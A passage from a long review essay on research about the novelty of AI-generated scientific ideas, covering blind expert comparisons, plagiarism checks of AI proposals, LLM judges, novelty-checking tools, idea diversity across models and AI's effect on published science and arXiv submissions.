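| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
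| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The gap in novelty held up whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The 0.80-point gap is a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The AI ideas' slightly lower feasibility scores could be due to chance.

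The program's entries were selected more heavily than the human ones. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study. They spent 5.5 hours on it on average and typically placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. The program generated thousands of ideas and submitted those it ranked highest. The study therefore compares middling ideas from fairly junior researchers with the best that a program could pick from its own output. This comparison is reasonable for anyone who wants decent ideas with little effort. For unusually novel research, the best human ideas matter more, and the sample probably contained few of them.

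Reviewers' comments fit the scores. They often described the human ideas as well grounded and likely to work, but as known techniques applied to new problems or small changes to existing methods. They complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or relied on unrealistic assumptions. The overall score correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). Average scores don't show what kinds of ideas humans and AI propose. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares these for ideas that start from the same earlier papers.

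Reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on whether the idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 66% and 72% for reviews of finished papers at two AI conferences. Averaging many reviews can reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, but one expert's rating of one idea gives very little information.

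The program also repeated itself, even though its prompt listed the titles of all the earlier ideas with an instruction to avoid them. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, and the share of new ones kept falling as it wrote more.

### After carrying out the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the program had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas. They could adjust details such as datasets but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind. The table gives scores for the same ideas before and after this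 work.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On novelty, the AI ideas lost about a point and the human ideas lost nothing. The human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance, especially the one in novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead in novelty, but the data don't show that they fell behind.

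Excitement and effectiveness ratings likely fell because reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results, and they often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of a finished paper could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, was expensive to run or had not been compared with the strongest competing methods. Six AI proposals also included evaluations by native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Reviewers had praised that part of one proposal and then criticized its absence from the paper. But leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

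The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea does not change the earlier work it is compared with. Perhaps the working code made it obvious that a method with an impressive name was a familiar one. Stricter reviewers in the second group can't fully explain the fall, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Scores for proposals hardly predicted scores for the finished work, and the AI proposals that reviewers had found most exciting tended to do somewhat worse on excitement afterwards. These results come from one old model and one kind of project, so they may not apply to newer systems or other fields, but they suggest caution about ratings based only on proposals.

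### AI hypotheses for scientists' own puzzles

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked for ratings from scientists who had just spent months on a problem, because they know it better than any outside reviewer. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal) from after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. They left out a large preprint archive for computing and mathematics, partly because language models have usually trained on its papers and might remember the authors' ideas.

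A reasoning model extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then received the puzzle and the background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The researchers sent the authors the five AI hypotheses that differed most from one another. The authors rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 returned usable answers, which gave 25,139 sets of ratings.

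The survey shows how the models' hypotheses differ from the authors' and which kinds of ideas scientists would take up. It does not directly measure whether AI hypotheses are more or less novel than human ones, because the authors did not rate their own hypotheses and knew that AI had written the ones they saw. Humans also chose all the puzzles, so the models had no chance to suggest a different question.

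#### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

A null hypothesis states that an effect or difference does not exist. Statisticians attach one to almost any test as a formality, but Bao and colleagues counted only cases in which the researchers actually predicted no effect. For example, one paper was about how the mix of political content in people's social media feeds affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The researchers predicted that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, reasoning that partisan hostility comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility. The reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

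Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models the paper's full introduction or letting them search the web did not close the gap. The most likely explanation is that journals publish few null results, so the models' training data contains few of them.

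This matters for novelty because a null hypothesis can contradict what a whole field believes. Physicists once assumed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but a famous 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it. If AI systems seldom suggest that an expected effect is missing, they will be poor at finding this kind of surprise. That pattern would also fit the earlier guess that a system trained on a field's literature will have difficulty proposing ideas that contradict the field's assumptions.

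The comparison isn't entirely fair because the authors had preliminary data and experience that no model had access to. People also propose null hypotheses so rarely that the gap affects fewer than one paper in a hundred.

#### Variety among reasoning models

To measure variety, Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Hypotheses from the 19 non-reasoning models clustered tightly. Those from the seven reasoning models spread out more, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human-written hypotheses.

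This is the best evidence so far that training on checkable problems, or at least thinking at length before answering, makes models less alike on open questions. The artificial hivemind may therefore be partly a feature of older models. But each model answered only once per paper, so the study doesn't show whether a thousand copies of one reasoning model would also give varied answers. The measure also can't distinguish a hypothesis about a different mechanism from one about a different molecule, and ideas that differ from each other may still all be familiar.

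#### What scientists would pursue

Scientists preferred hypotheses that were likely to be true over novel ones. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average. The difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis would need about 2.6 extra points of novelty to make up for one lost point of probability.

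The scientists also preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own, rating them as more feasible and more probable but less novel. The most cited scientists were slightly less willing than the least cited to pursue any AI hypothesis, by 0.16 points, although they rated the hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability.

Preferring probable ideas is sensible for someone with one laboratory and a limited budget. But if scientists choose from AI suggestions in this way, they will tend to pass over the most novel ones. Bao and colleagues think this may explain why research that uses AI seems to be narrowing even though reasoning models are as varied as human authors. However, what people say they would pursue may differ from what they actually pursue.

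They looked for a wider effect in the titles and abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null statement, whether a prediction or a result, had been falling for years. It rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where AI research is more common. The average topic of each field also moved away from its 2010 position faster than before. In medicine, the spread of topics grew briefly and then shrank.

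These trends fit the survey, but they are only weak evidence that AI caused the change, because nobody knows which papers relied on AI for their ideas. Polishing the text with language models doesn't seem to be responsible, since polishing 100,000 older abstracts left the share of null statements unchanged. Larger datasets could have made null results less common. In medicine, the decline of COVID-19 research after 2022 might also have affected the spread of topics.

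### Ideas that somebody had already had

Reviewers can judge an idea's novelty only against papers they know or find. In the first study of ideas about prompting, reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier work as evidence that an idea was not new. However, the reviewers were not checking whether ideas had been copied.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that the AI-written research documents they reviewed were plagiarized and to search for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' program, using fewer starting ideas, and four proposals that the program's creators had published as examples. The other ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system that carries out research projects and writes them up. Experts gave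 a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, a 4 if a large part of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit, and a 1 if the document was completely original.

The researchers wrote to the supposed sources' authors and changed the scores where these authors disagreed. Seven documents kept a 5 and five kept a 4, so 24% of the documents borrowed heavily from work they did not cite. The figure rises to 36% if it includes claims that went unconfirmed because the researchers could not reach the source's authors. The experts judged only about a third of the documents to be mostly or completely original.

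"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the copied AI proposals, described a method for estimating how confident a language model should be in its answers. The method was the same as in a 2023 paper, with the "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". Its authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in the original study had given the proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the AI average of 4.85.

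Copying on this scale could reverse the original result. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas in that study were copies, and reviewers had rated them about as highly as the rest. If reviewers had recognized the copies and given each the lowest novelty score, the AI average would have fallen from 5.64 to about 4.5, below the human average of 4.84.

This calculation is limited because Gupta and Pruthi did not run the same search on human proposals, some of which would surely have failed it too. People who expect plagiarism are also likely to see it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. A score of 4 describes recombination without proper credit, which is dishonest scholarship but can still be novel. The 14% of documents that scored 5 are more clearly failures of novelty.

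Experts' ignorance of earlier work probably raises their ratings of AI ideas more than their ratings of human ideas. A specialist usually remembers which papers an idea came from and knows which of these papers their colleagues have read. A language model can reword methods from papers that no reviewer has read, and it has no reliable record of its sources.

### LLM judges

Because expert reviews are slow and expensive, many AI research systems use an LLM judge to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. The best judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the experts 53% of the time, even less often than the experts agreed with one another.

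Bao and colleagues gave three newer models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists in their survey. The models' ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings at 0.35 or less on every question. The models scored almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores. Telling the models to use the extremes of the scale barely helped. When two of the models also rated the authors' own hypotheses, both gave the AI hypotheses higher average novelty scores. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

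No scientist in that survey rated both kinds of hypothesis, so these numbers don't prove the LLM judges wrong. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared LLM judges directly with experts, using research questions instead of full ideas. The researchers took 746 well-cited computer science papers and used language models to reconstruct the questions each paper set out to answer. Other models read the earlier work behind a paper and wrote five new questions. On 50 examples, two LLM judges and two human experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the one reconstructed from the paper. The experts did not know which was which. The table shows how often each evaluator found one question less obvious than the other.

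| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The two experts agreed on 60% of the examples, while Gemini agreed with the first expert on only 22%. Both LLM judges placed GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' for non-obviousness in 27% of the full set of examples when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

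The test put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because the human questions came from successful papers, and the experts may have recognized some of them. That could explain why the experts preferred the human questions, but not why the LLM judges so confidently preferred GPT-5.5's. LLM judges may rate AI questions highly because they resemble questions the judges would write themselves. In earlier experiments, LLM judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own.

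The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and tied to the papers the model had just read. The LLM judges could detect this when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it directly. On a 0–3 scale of how closely a question stuck to a single source, Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and the models' questions averages between 1.00 and 1.55. A measure of distance between texts gave the opposite result, because the authors' questions were worded more like the earlier papers than the AI questions were. A narrow question can still be new, but it is less likely to open a research direction.

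LLM judges improve when they are trained on expert opinions. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on their survey, and in biology it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time. The best existing LLM judge was correct 61% of the time across all fields in direct comparisons, and the judges' choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question. However, the trained model learned what today's scientists regard as novel, so it may overlook ideas that they overlook, as a similar model trained on the opinions of biologists in the 1860s would presumably have overlooked Mendel's work.

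### Checking ideas against earlier papers

Since neither experts nor LLM judges can be relied on to know the literature, a program could search for earlier work instead. Gupta and Pruthi tested this with 480 proposals that a language model had deliberately copied from published papers. Given a proposal and its source together, language models recognized the copy about 89% of the time. But when they had to find the source with a search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search tool, detected none of the 36 copies they were given.

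A check can also be too strict and reject new ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in the novelty checks of seven AI research systems and evaluation tools. To test for missed copies, they had a language model disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals, at four levels of difficulty, and gave each check a set of up to 20 papers that included the original. To test for wrongly rejected ideas, they removed the original from the set, so the check should have accepted the proposal.

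To test for false alarms, they needed ideas that were new at the time. They had a model write 3,000 proposals that built on papers from a 2025 conference, then looked for those with a contribution that was absent from earlier literature but appeared in papers after March 2026. They found 407 and used 400. A good check should accept these ideas, because researchers went on to publish part of each one.

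| Novelty check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' program | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

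Most of the checks either rejected a large share of the new ideas or let most copies through, but CoI-Agent did well on both tests. ResearchAgent and ScholarEval give scores instead of verdicts, so Liu and colleagues had to choose a pass mark for each, and a different mark would change their results.

The last row shows the researchers' own check, which splits a proposal into separate claims. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims in earlier papers and rates how fully they cover it. A stronger model then reads all the ratings and decides whether the proposal as a whole is new, so that one familiar claim doesn't lead it to reject an otherwise new proposal. When the final model read only the most similar abstracts, without the claim-by-claim ratings, it rejected 11.8% of the new ideas instead of 1.5%.

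The first row shows how much a check depends on its search. When Gupta and Pruthi ran the check inside the original program, with its own search engine, it discarded only about 1% of proposals and let copies through. When Liu and colleagues gave the same check a short list of closely related papers and a newer model as judge, it rejected nearly everything. ClaimNov also searches a small set, with 20 papers for the copies and at most 400 for the new ideas. Its 97% success rate on copies therefore doesn't measure how well it would find a match among millions of papers, which was the hardest step for earlier checks. The test covers only AI research, and the same model disguised the papers and judged them.

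Each of the 400 new ideas contains something that researchers published within months, so they are all ideas that people were about to have. A check that accepts them might still reject an idea that nobody in the field would have thought of for decades, and the test includes no such ideas. About one in seven of the 3,000 proposals contained a contribution that soon appeared in somebody else's paper, which suggests that human researchers are already close to a good share of the new ideas language models produce.

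## Patterns across large collections of ideas and papers

Experts and novelty checks assess one idea at a time, so they would miss that a system keeps producing the same kind of idea. Suppose an AI system proposes a hundred studies, each applying a machine-learning method to a disease on which nobody has tried it. A reviewer who saw any one of them could reasonably call it novel. But none of them tests whether doctors are wrong about what causes the disease, or offers a better way to measure it.

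This kind of narrowness is harder to spot than the repetition in Si and colleagues' program, which generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, most of them near-duplicates. Software can delete duplicates, but it would keep all hundred of these studies. To detect the narrowness, researchers have to sort a large collection of ideas by kind and compare it with a collection of human ideas.

### Nine models and 11,683 papers

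*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, by Ziyu Chen, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan, compares human and LLM ideas using 11,683 published papers. About half came from three leading machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the natural sciences.

For each paper, a language model summarized the central idea as a motivation and a method. It also picked out the four to eight earlier papers that had most directly shaped the idea, leaving out any paper if the authors would probably have had the same idea without it. Nine language models then each proposed one new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, so they started from roughly the same reading as the human authors.

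The researchers sorted every idea by why the study is needed and by how it contributes, with seven categories for each. Any reason can go with any contribution.

| Why the study is needed | How it contributes |
|---|---|
| Findings conflict or a result is puzzling | Joins or unifies separate lines of work |
| Nobody can explain an effect | Makes earlier work apply more widely |
| Earlier work holds only under narrow assumptions | Makes a method more reliable |
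| Measurements or other evidence are missing | Derives a theory, proof or definition |
| Separate literatures need connecting | Measures or maps something |
| Existing methods fail or carry risks | Builds a tool, system or material |
| Existing methods cost too much time, money or data | Searches for a better or cheaper solution |

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, assigned the categories. Two of the researchers checked 150 of its answers and agreed with it closely (a kappa of 0.84 for reasons and 0.81 for contributions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They could see its answers while they judged, though, which probably raised the agreement.

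The models' ideas were much more alike in kind than the human ones. The need to connect separate literatures motivated 12.1% of human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of AI ideas, depending on the model. Joining separate lines of work was the main contribution of 5.1% of human ideas and, across the models, 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas.

To measure how evenly a set of ideas spreads over the categories, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy. With *k* categories, and a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of the ideas in category *c*, it is

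$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The score is 1 if every category has the same share of the ideas and 0 if all the ideas fall into one category. With four categories, for example, the score is 0.68 if one has 70% of the ideas and the others have 10% each. The table gives scores for the human ideas and for six of the nine models, along with how often humans and each of these models proposed connecting separate literatures.

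| Source of ideas | Entropy of reasons | Entropy of contributions | Connecting literatures, machine learning | Connecting literatures, natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.926 | 0.920 | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 | 0.879 | 58.7% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.874 | 58.8% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.642 | 0.828 | 71.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.745 | 70.0% | 36.9% |
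| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 | 0.814 | 71.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.550 | 0.735 | 82.3% | 45.2% |

Gemini came closest to the human mix of reasons, but more than a third of its ideas would have to move to a different category to match it.

Claude's results show that individually good ideas can form a narrow set. GPT-5.4-mini also scored each idea from 0 to 3 for how precisely it identified the obstacle to progress. Claude averaged 2.60 and the human authors 2.56, and Claude's ideas contained less generic wording. Yet almost half of Claude's ideas were attempts to connect separate literatures.

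The researchers then reduced each human idea, and each idea from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to a single sentence and looked at its main verb. "Integrate" was the verb in 34.2% of the models' sentences and 2.4% of the human ones. People were far more likely to replace something (9.1% against 0.9%) or to separate two things that earlier work had treated together (2.3% against 0.2%). A typical human paper finds one faulty part of an existing method or theory and changes it. Connecting literatures is what Boden calls combinational creativity. The study measured how often models propose combinations, but not whether the combinations were any good.

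The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea from the same starting papers. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity was 0.83 between the two models' ideas, 0.72 between Qwen's and the human ideas, and 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the human ideas. This fits other researchers' finding that models give similar answers to open questions.

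### Longer reasoning made the ideas narrower

Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash can either answer directly or reason at length first. Reasoning made both of them less varied.

| Model | Connecting literatures | Joining lines of work | Entropy of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 49.7% | 38.7% | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 71.1% | 52.2% | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | 52.2% | 22.5% | 0.683 |
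| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 59.1% | 30.7% | 0.620 |

This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues, who found that hypotheses from reasoning models were about as spread out as those of human authors. But Bao and colleagues measured how far apart hypotheses were in meaning, and two proposals on very different subjects can both connect one literature to another. They also compared different models, whereas Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model. That tests the effect of thinking longer before answering, but not the effect of the training that produces reasoning models. Such training may make models' hypotheses more varied, while thinking longer about a handful of papers may lead models to look for an idea that uses all of them.

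### How much of the gap comes from the design?

The human ideas in the study were all published after researchers had tried other ideas that failed and listened to colleagues and reviewers, while the models gave their first idea. People's first ideas may also tend to combine existing techniques, since reviewers in Si and colleagues' study often described the human proposals as known techniques applied to new problems. A fairer test would give researchers the same abstracts and ask them for an idea on the spot.

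The task itself may also lead models to combine ideas. Someone given six papers and asked for a new idea will naturally try to connect them. The original instructions encouraged this by describing the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature". Chen and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wording with two models. The share of ideas that connected literatures fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts made both connect literatures slightly more often. So the wording does not explain this tendency, but every version still gave the model a few papers and told it to work only from those, a restriction the human authors did not have.

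All nine models in the study are now some way behind the strongest, and the results don't show clearly whether better models would have a wider range of reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest range, which suggests that more capable models have a wider one. But in each of the three model families studied in two sizes, the larger model had a slightly narrower range than the smaller one.

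Even if the gap is real, the human mix of ideas isn't necessarily the right one. The link Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome had gone unnoticed because few people were looking for connections between distant literatures. If human researchers make too few such connections, a model that mostly looks for them could be useful to a field.

### Agents instructed to be original

Chen and colleagues asked each model once, without letting it search for more reading or improve its first attempt. Research agents, programs that direct a language model through several steps of a project, can do both. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested whether these abilities make ideas more adventurous. They collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine and physics to business and sociology.

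Each run began with five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. The researchers generated ideas in five ways. The simplest was a single request to a language model, and the other four were agent designs. AI Scientist criticizes and revises its own idea, ResearchAgent works in stages and scores each one, Agent Laboratory simulates a discussion between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between hypotheses. These four could search for more papers, but only ones already available at the time. All five methods included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's instructions called for an idea "unlike anything seen before".

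Like Bao and colleagues, Tang and Yang represented the meaning of each text as a point in a mathematical space, given by a list of numbers **e**. They measured the breadth of a set of *n* ideas as the average distance between all possible pairs:

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

Two identical texts have a distance of 0. The comparison group for breadth was the human papers used as starting points. For three other measures, it was later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

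| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas scored lower on all four measures, and the more elaborate agents did not close the gap. The AI ideas were less broad than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were very slightly broader, though the difference could be due to chance.

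Breadth is the fairest of the four measures because it compares large groups of texts in the same research area, but the gap is only 7.5%. The distance measure favours human papers because the AI ideas had to build on all five starting papers, while a later paper counts as a follow-up if it cites just one. It may cite that paper only for a statistical technique and otherwise be about something else.

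Ideas that nobody was about to have score low on the keyword measure, as they do on Artiles and colleagues' test on later papers. The AI ideas also stayed close to their starting papers, so their low score can't be taken as a good sign, as it could be if they were more remote.

The citation score is the weakest measure. An AI idea has no citations, so Tang and Yang averaged the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on papers with known citations, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.155.

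Four of the five models were fairly small ones that anyone can download. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was much more capable but produced only about 1% of the ideas because of its cost. Its citation score matched that of human papers, but its ideas were the least broad of any model's, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. In this small sample at least, the more capable model's ideas scored better on citations but covered a narrower range.

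### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea with its five starting papers. A new method appeared in 90.4% of the ideas and a new research question in only 10.5%. Three other language models repeated the comparison, and all three agreed with one another on about three-quarters of the ideas.

One set of starting papers was about how a machine-learning program trained on networks can take account of links between distant points. The five methods, all using the same language model, produced PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. All five ideas address that same problem and differ only in technique.

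New questions were more common in sociology and business, perhaps because social and commercial changes keep raising them. Tang and Yang do not report how often human researchers ask a question that is missing from the work they build on, and people may also do this rarely, since most research is exploratory in Boden's sense. Still, new research directions often start with new questions, and this result is evidence that AI systems rarely ask them when a person has already chosen the reading.

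### Papers by scientists who use AI

Nobody had to act on the ideas in these two studies. In published research, people decide how to use AI, and their choices can narrow or widen a field regardless of the ideas the AI produces. Scientists may pick a model's more conventional suggestions, as Bao and colleagues' survey implies they would. An AI tool that suggests nothing may also attract people to some projects by making them much easier than others.

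The largest study of published research is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to classify papers by their titles and abstracts identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

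Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who did not. Some of this advantage probably comes from existing differences between scientists who take up AI and those who don't, but a gap remained when the researchers compared scientists who had started from similar positions.

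To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues also represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space. They drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers. For each batch they found the average position *c* and then the distance to the paper furthest from it:

$$\text{Knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Based on the papers' positions, the median ground covered by AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that covered by other papers. AI papers covered less ground in all six disciplines and in over 70% of the more than 200 subfields.

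Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Papers that share any method will probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general, because each method suits some problems better than others. AI is used in fewer than one paper in a hundred, so it could hardly have shrunk the range of science as a whole by 4.63%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

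Their evidence on how papers relate to one another is more worrying. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. When a new field forms, researchers normally respond to one another's work as well as to the paper that started it. With AI papers, many researchers seem to respond separately to one famous result, and some unknowingly duplicate each other. However, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that cited a given non-AI paper, so an individual AI paper does not seem to lead to narrower research.

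Hao and colleagues found that data availability best explained which topics scientists used AI to study. Topics with plentiful data drew far more AI research, while a topic's popularity, its funding and the impact of its papers barely predicted whether scientists would use AI on it. The researchers worry that questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, will fall behind.

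This narrowing has little to do with AI's own ideas. Most of the AI in these papers was not a language model. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data or make predictions from it and cannot propose a research question. People chose the topics, and they chose ones that suited the tool. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the most recent papers, from the language-model period, but their data stop in March 2025, and they call that part of the analysis preliminary. Bao and colleagues' trend in null statements covers more of this period, but it can't isolate the effect of AI's ideas either.

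### When AI supplies the missing data

If scientists follow the data, an AI system that produces data where there was none should have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a good test. Determining a structure in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so for many proteins nobody had done it. AlphaFold predicted structures for these proteins.

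Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold increased by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold proposes no research questions, but it shifted attention towards less-studied proteins. Early-stage drug development has shown no such shift so far. Laboratories still determine structures at almost the same rate as before, and seem to use AlphaFold's predictions to help.

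Hao and colleagues' result and this one are consistent if an AI tool's effect depends on which research it makes easier. A tool that needs a large dataset draws researchers to topics that already have one, while a tool that fills gaps in the data opens up topics that researchers had avoided. Language models could have either effect. They can summarize an unfamiliar literature or write the code for an unfamiliar analysis, which should make it easier for researchers to work outside their own field. They can also make it very quick to write another paper like those the author has already written.

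A trial could separate these effects from the effect of the models' ideas. Researchers could offer one group of scientists an AI system for coding and reading, offer a second group the same system with suggested research questions, and offer a third group neither. After a year, they could compare the range of projects each group had started to see whether any narrowing came from the suggestions or from the help with coding and reading.

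### The arXiv cap

AI has almost certainly made papers easier to produce. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

On October 1, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026) explains in arXiv's announcement of the rule, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026), writing for the technology site 404 Media, reports that arXiv also introduced the cap because moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors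 dividing one study into several papers. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors sent in many weak papers and took up much of the volunteer moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. A change that small over a single month doesn't show whether the cap slowed the growth.

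The moderators' complaint about narrow papers is based on experience, not measurement. It also does not show that AI systems have narrow ideas, since authors can use AI to write up thin ideas of their own. The surge in submissions is better evidence of the limit in Weitzman's model, the capacity to evaluate ideas, because arXiv relies on volunteer evaluators whose numbers do not grow with submissions.

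Measures against the flood may also make it harder for unusual work to reach readers. The cap applies regardless of quality, so an author with six good results must now spread them over three months. According to Gault, arXiv has also required new authors since January to have an endorsement from an existing one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. An endorsement will be harder to get for someone from another field who knows nobody in the new one than for an established researcher's student.

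## The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture

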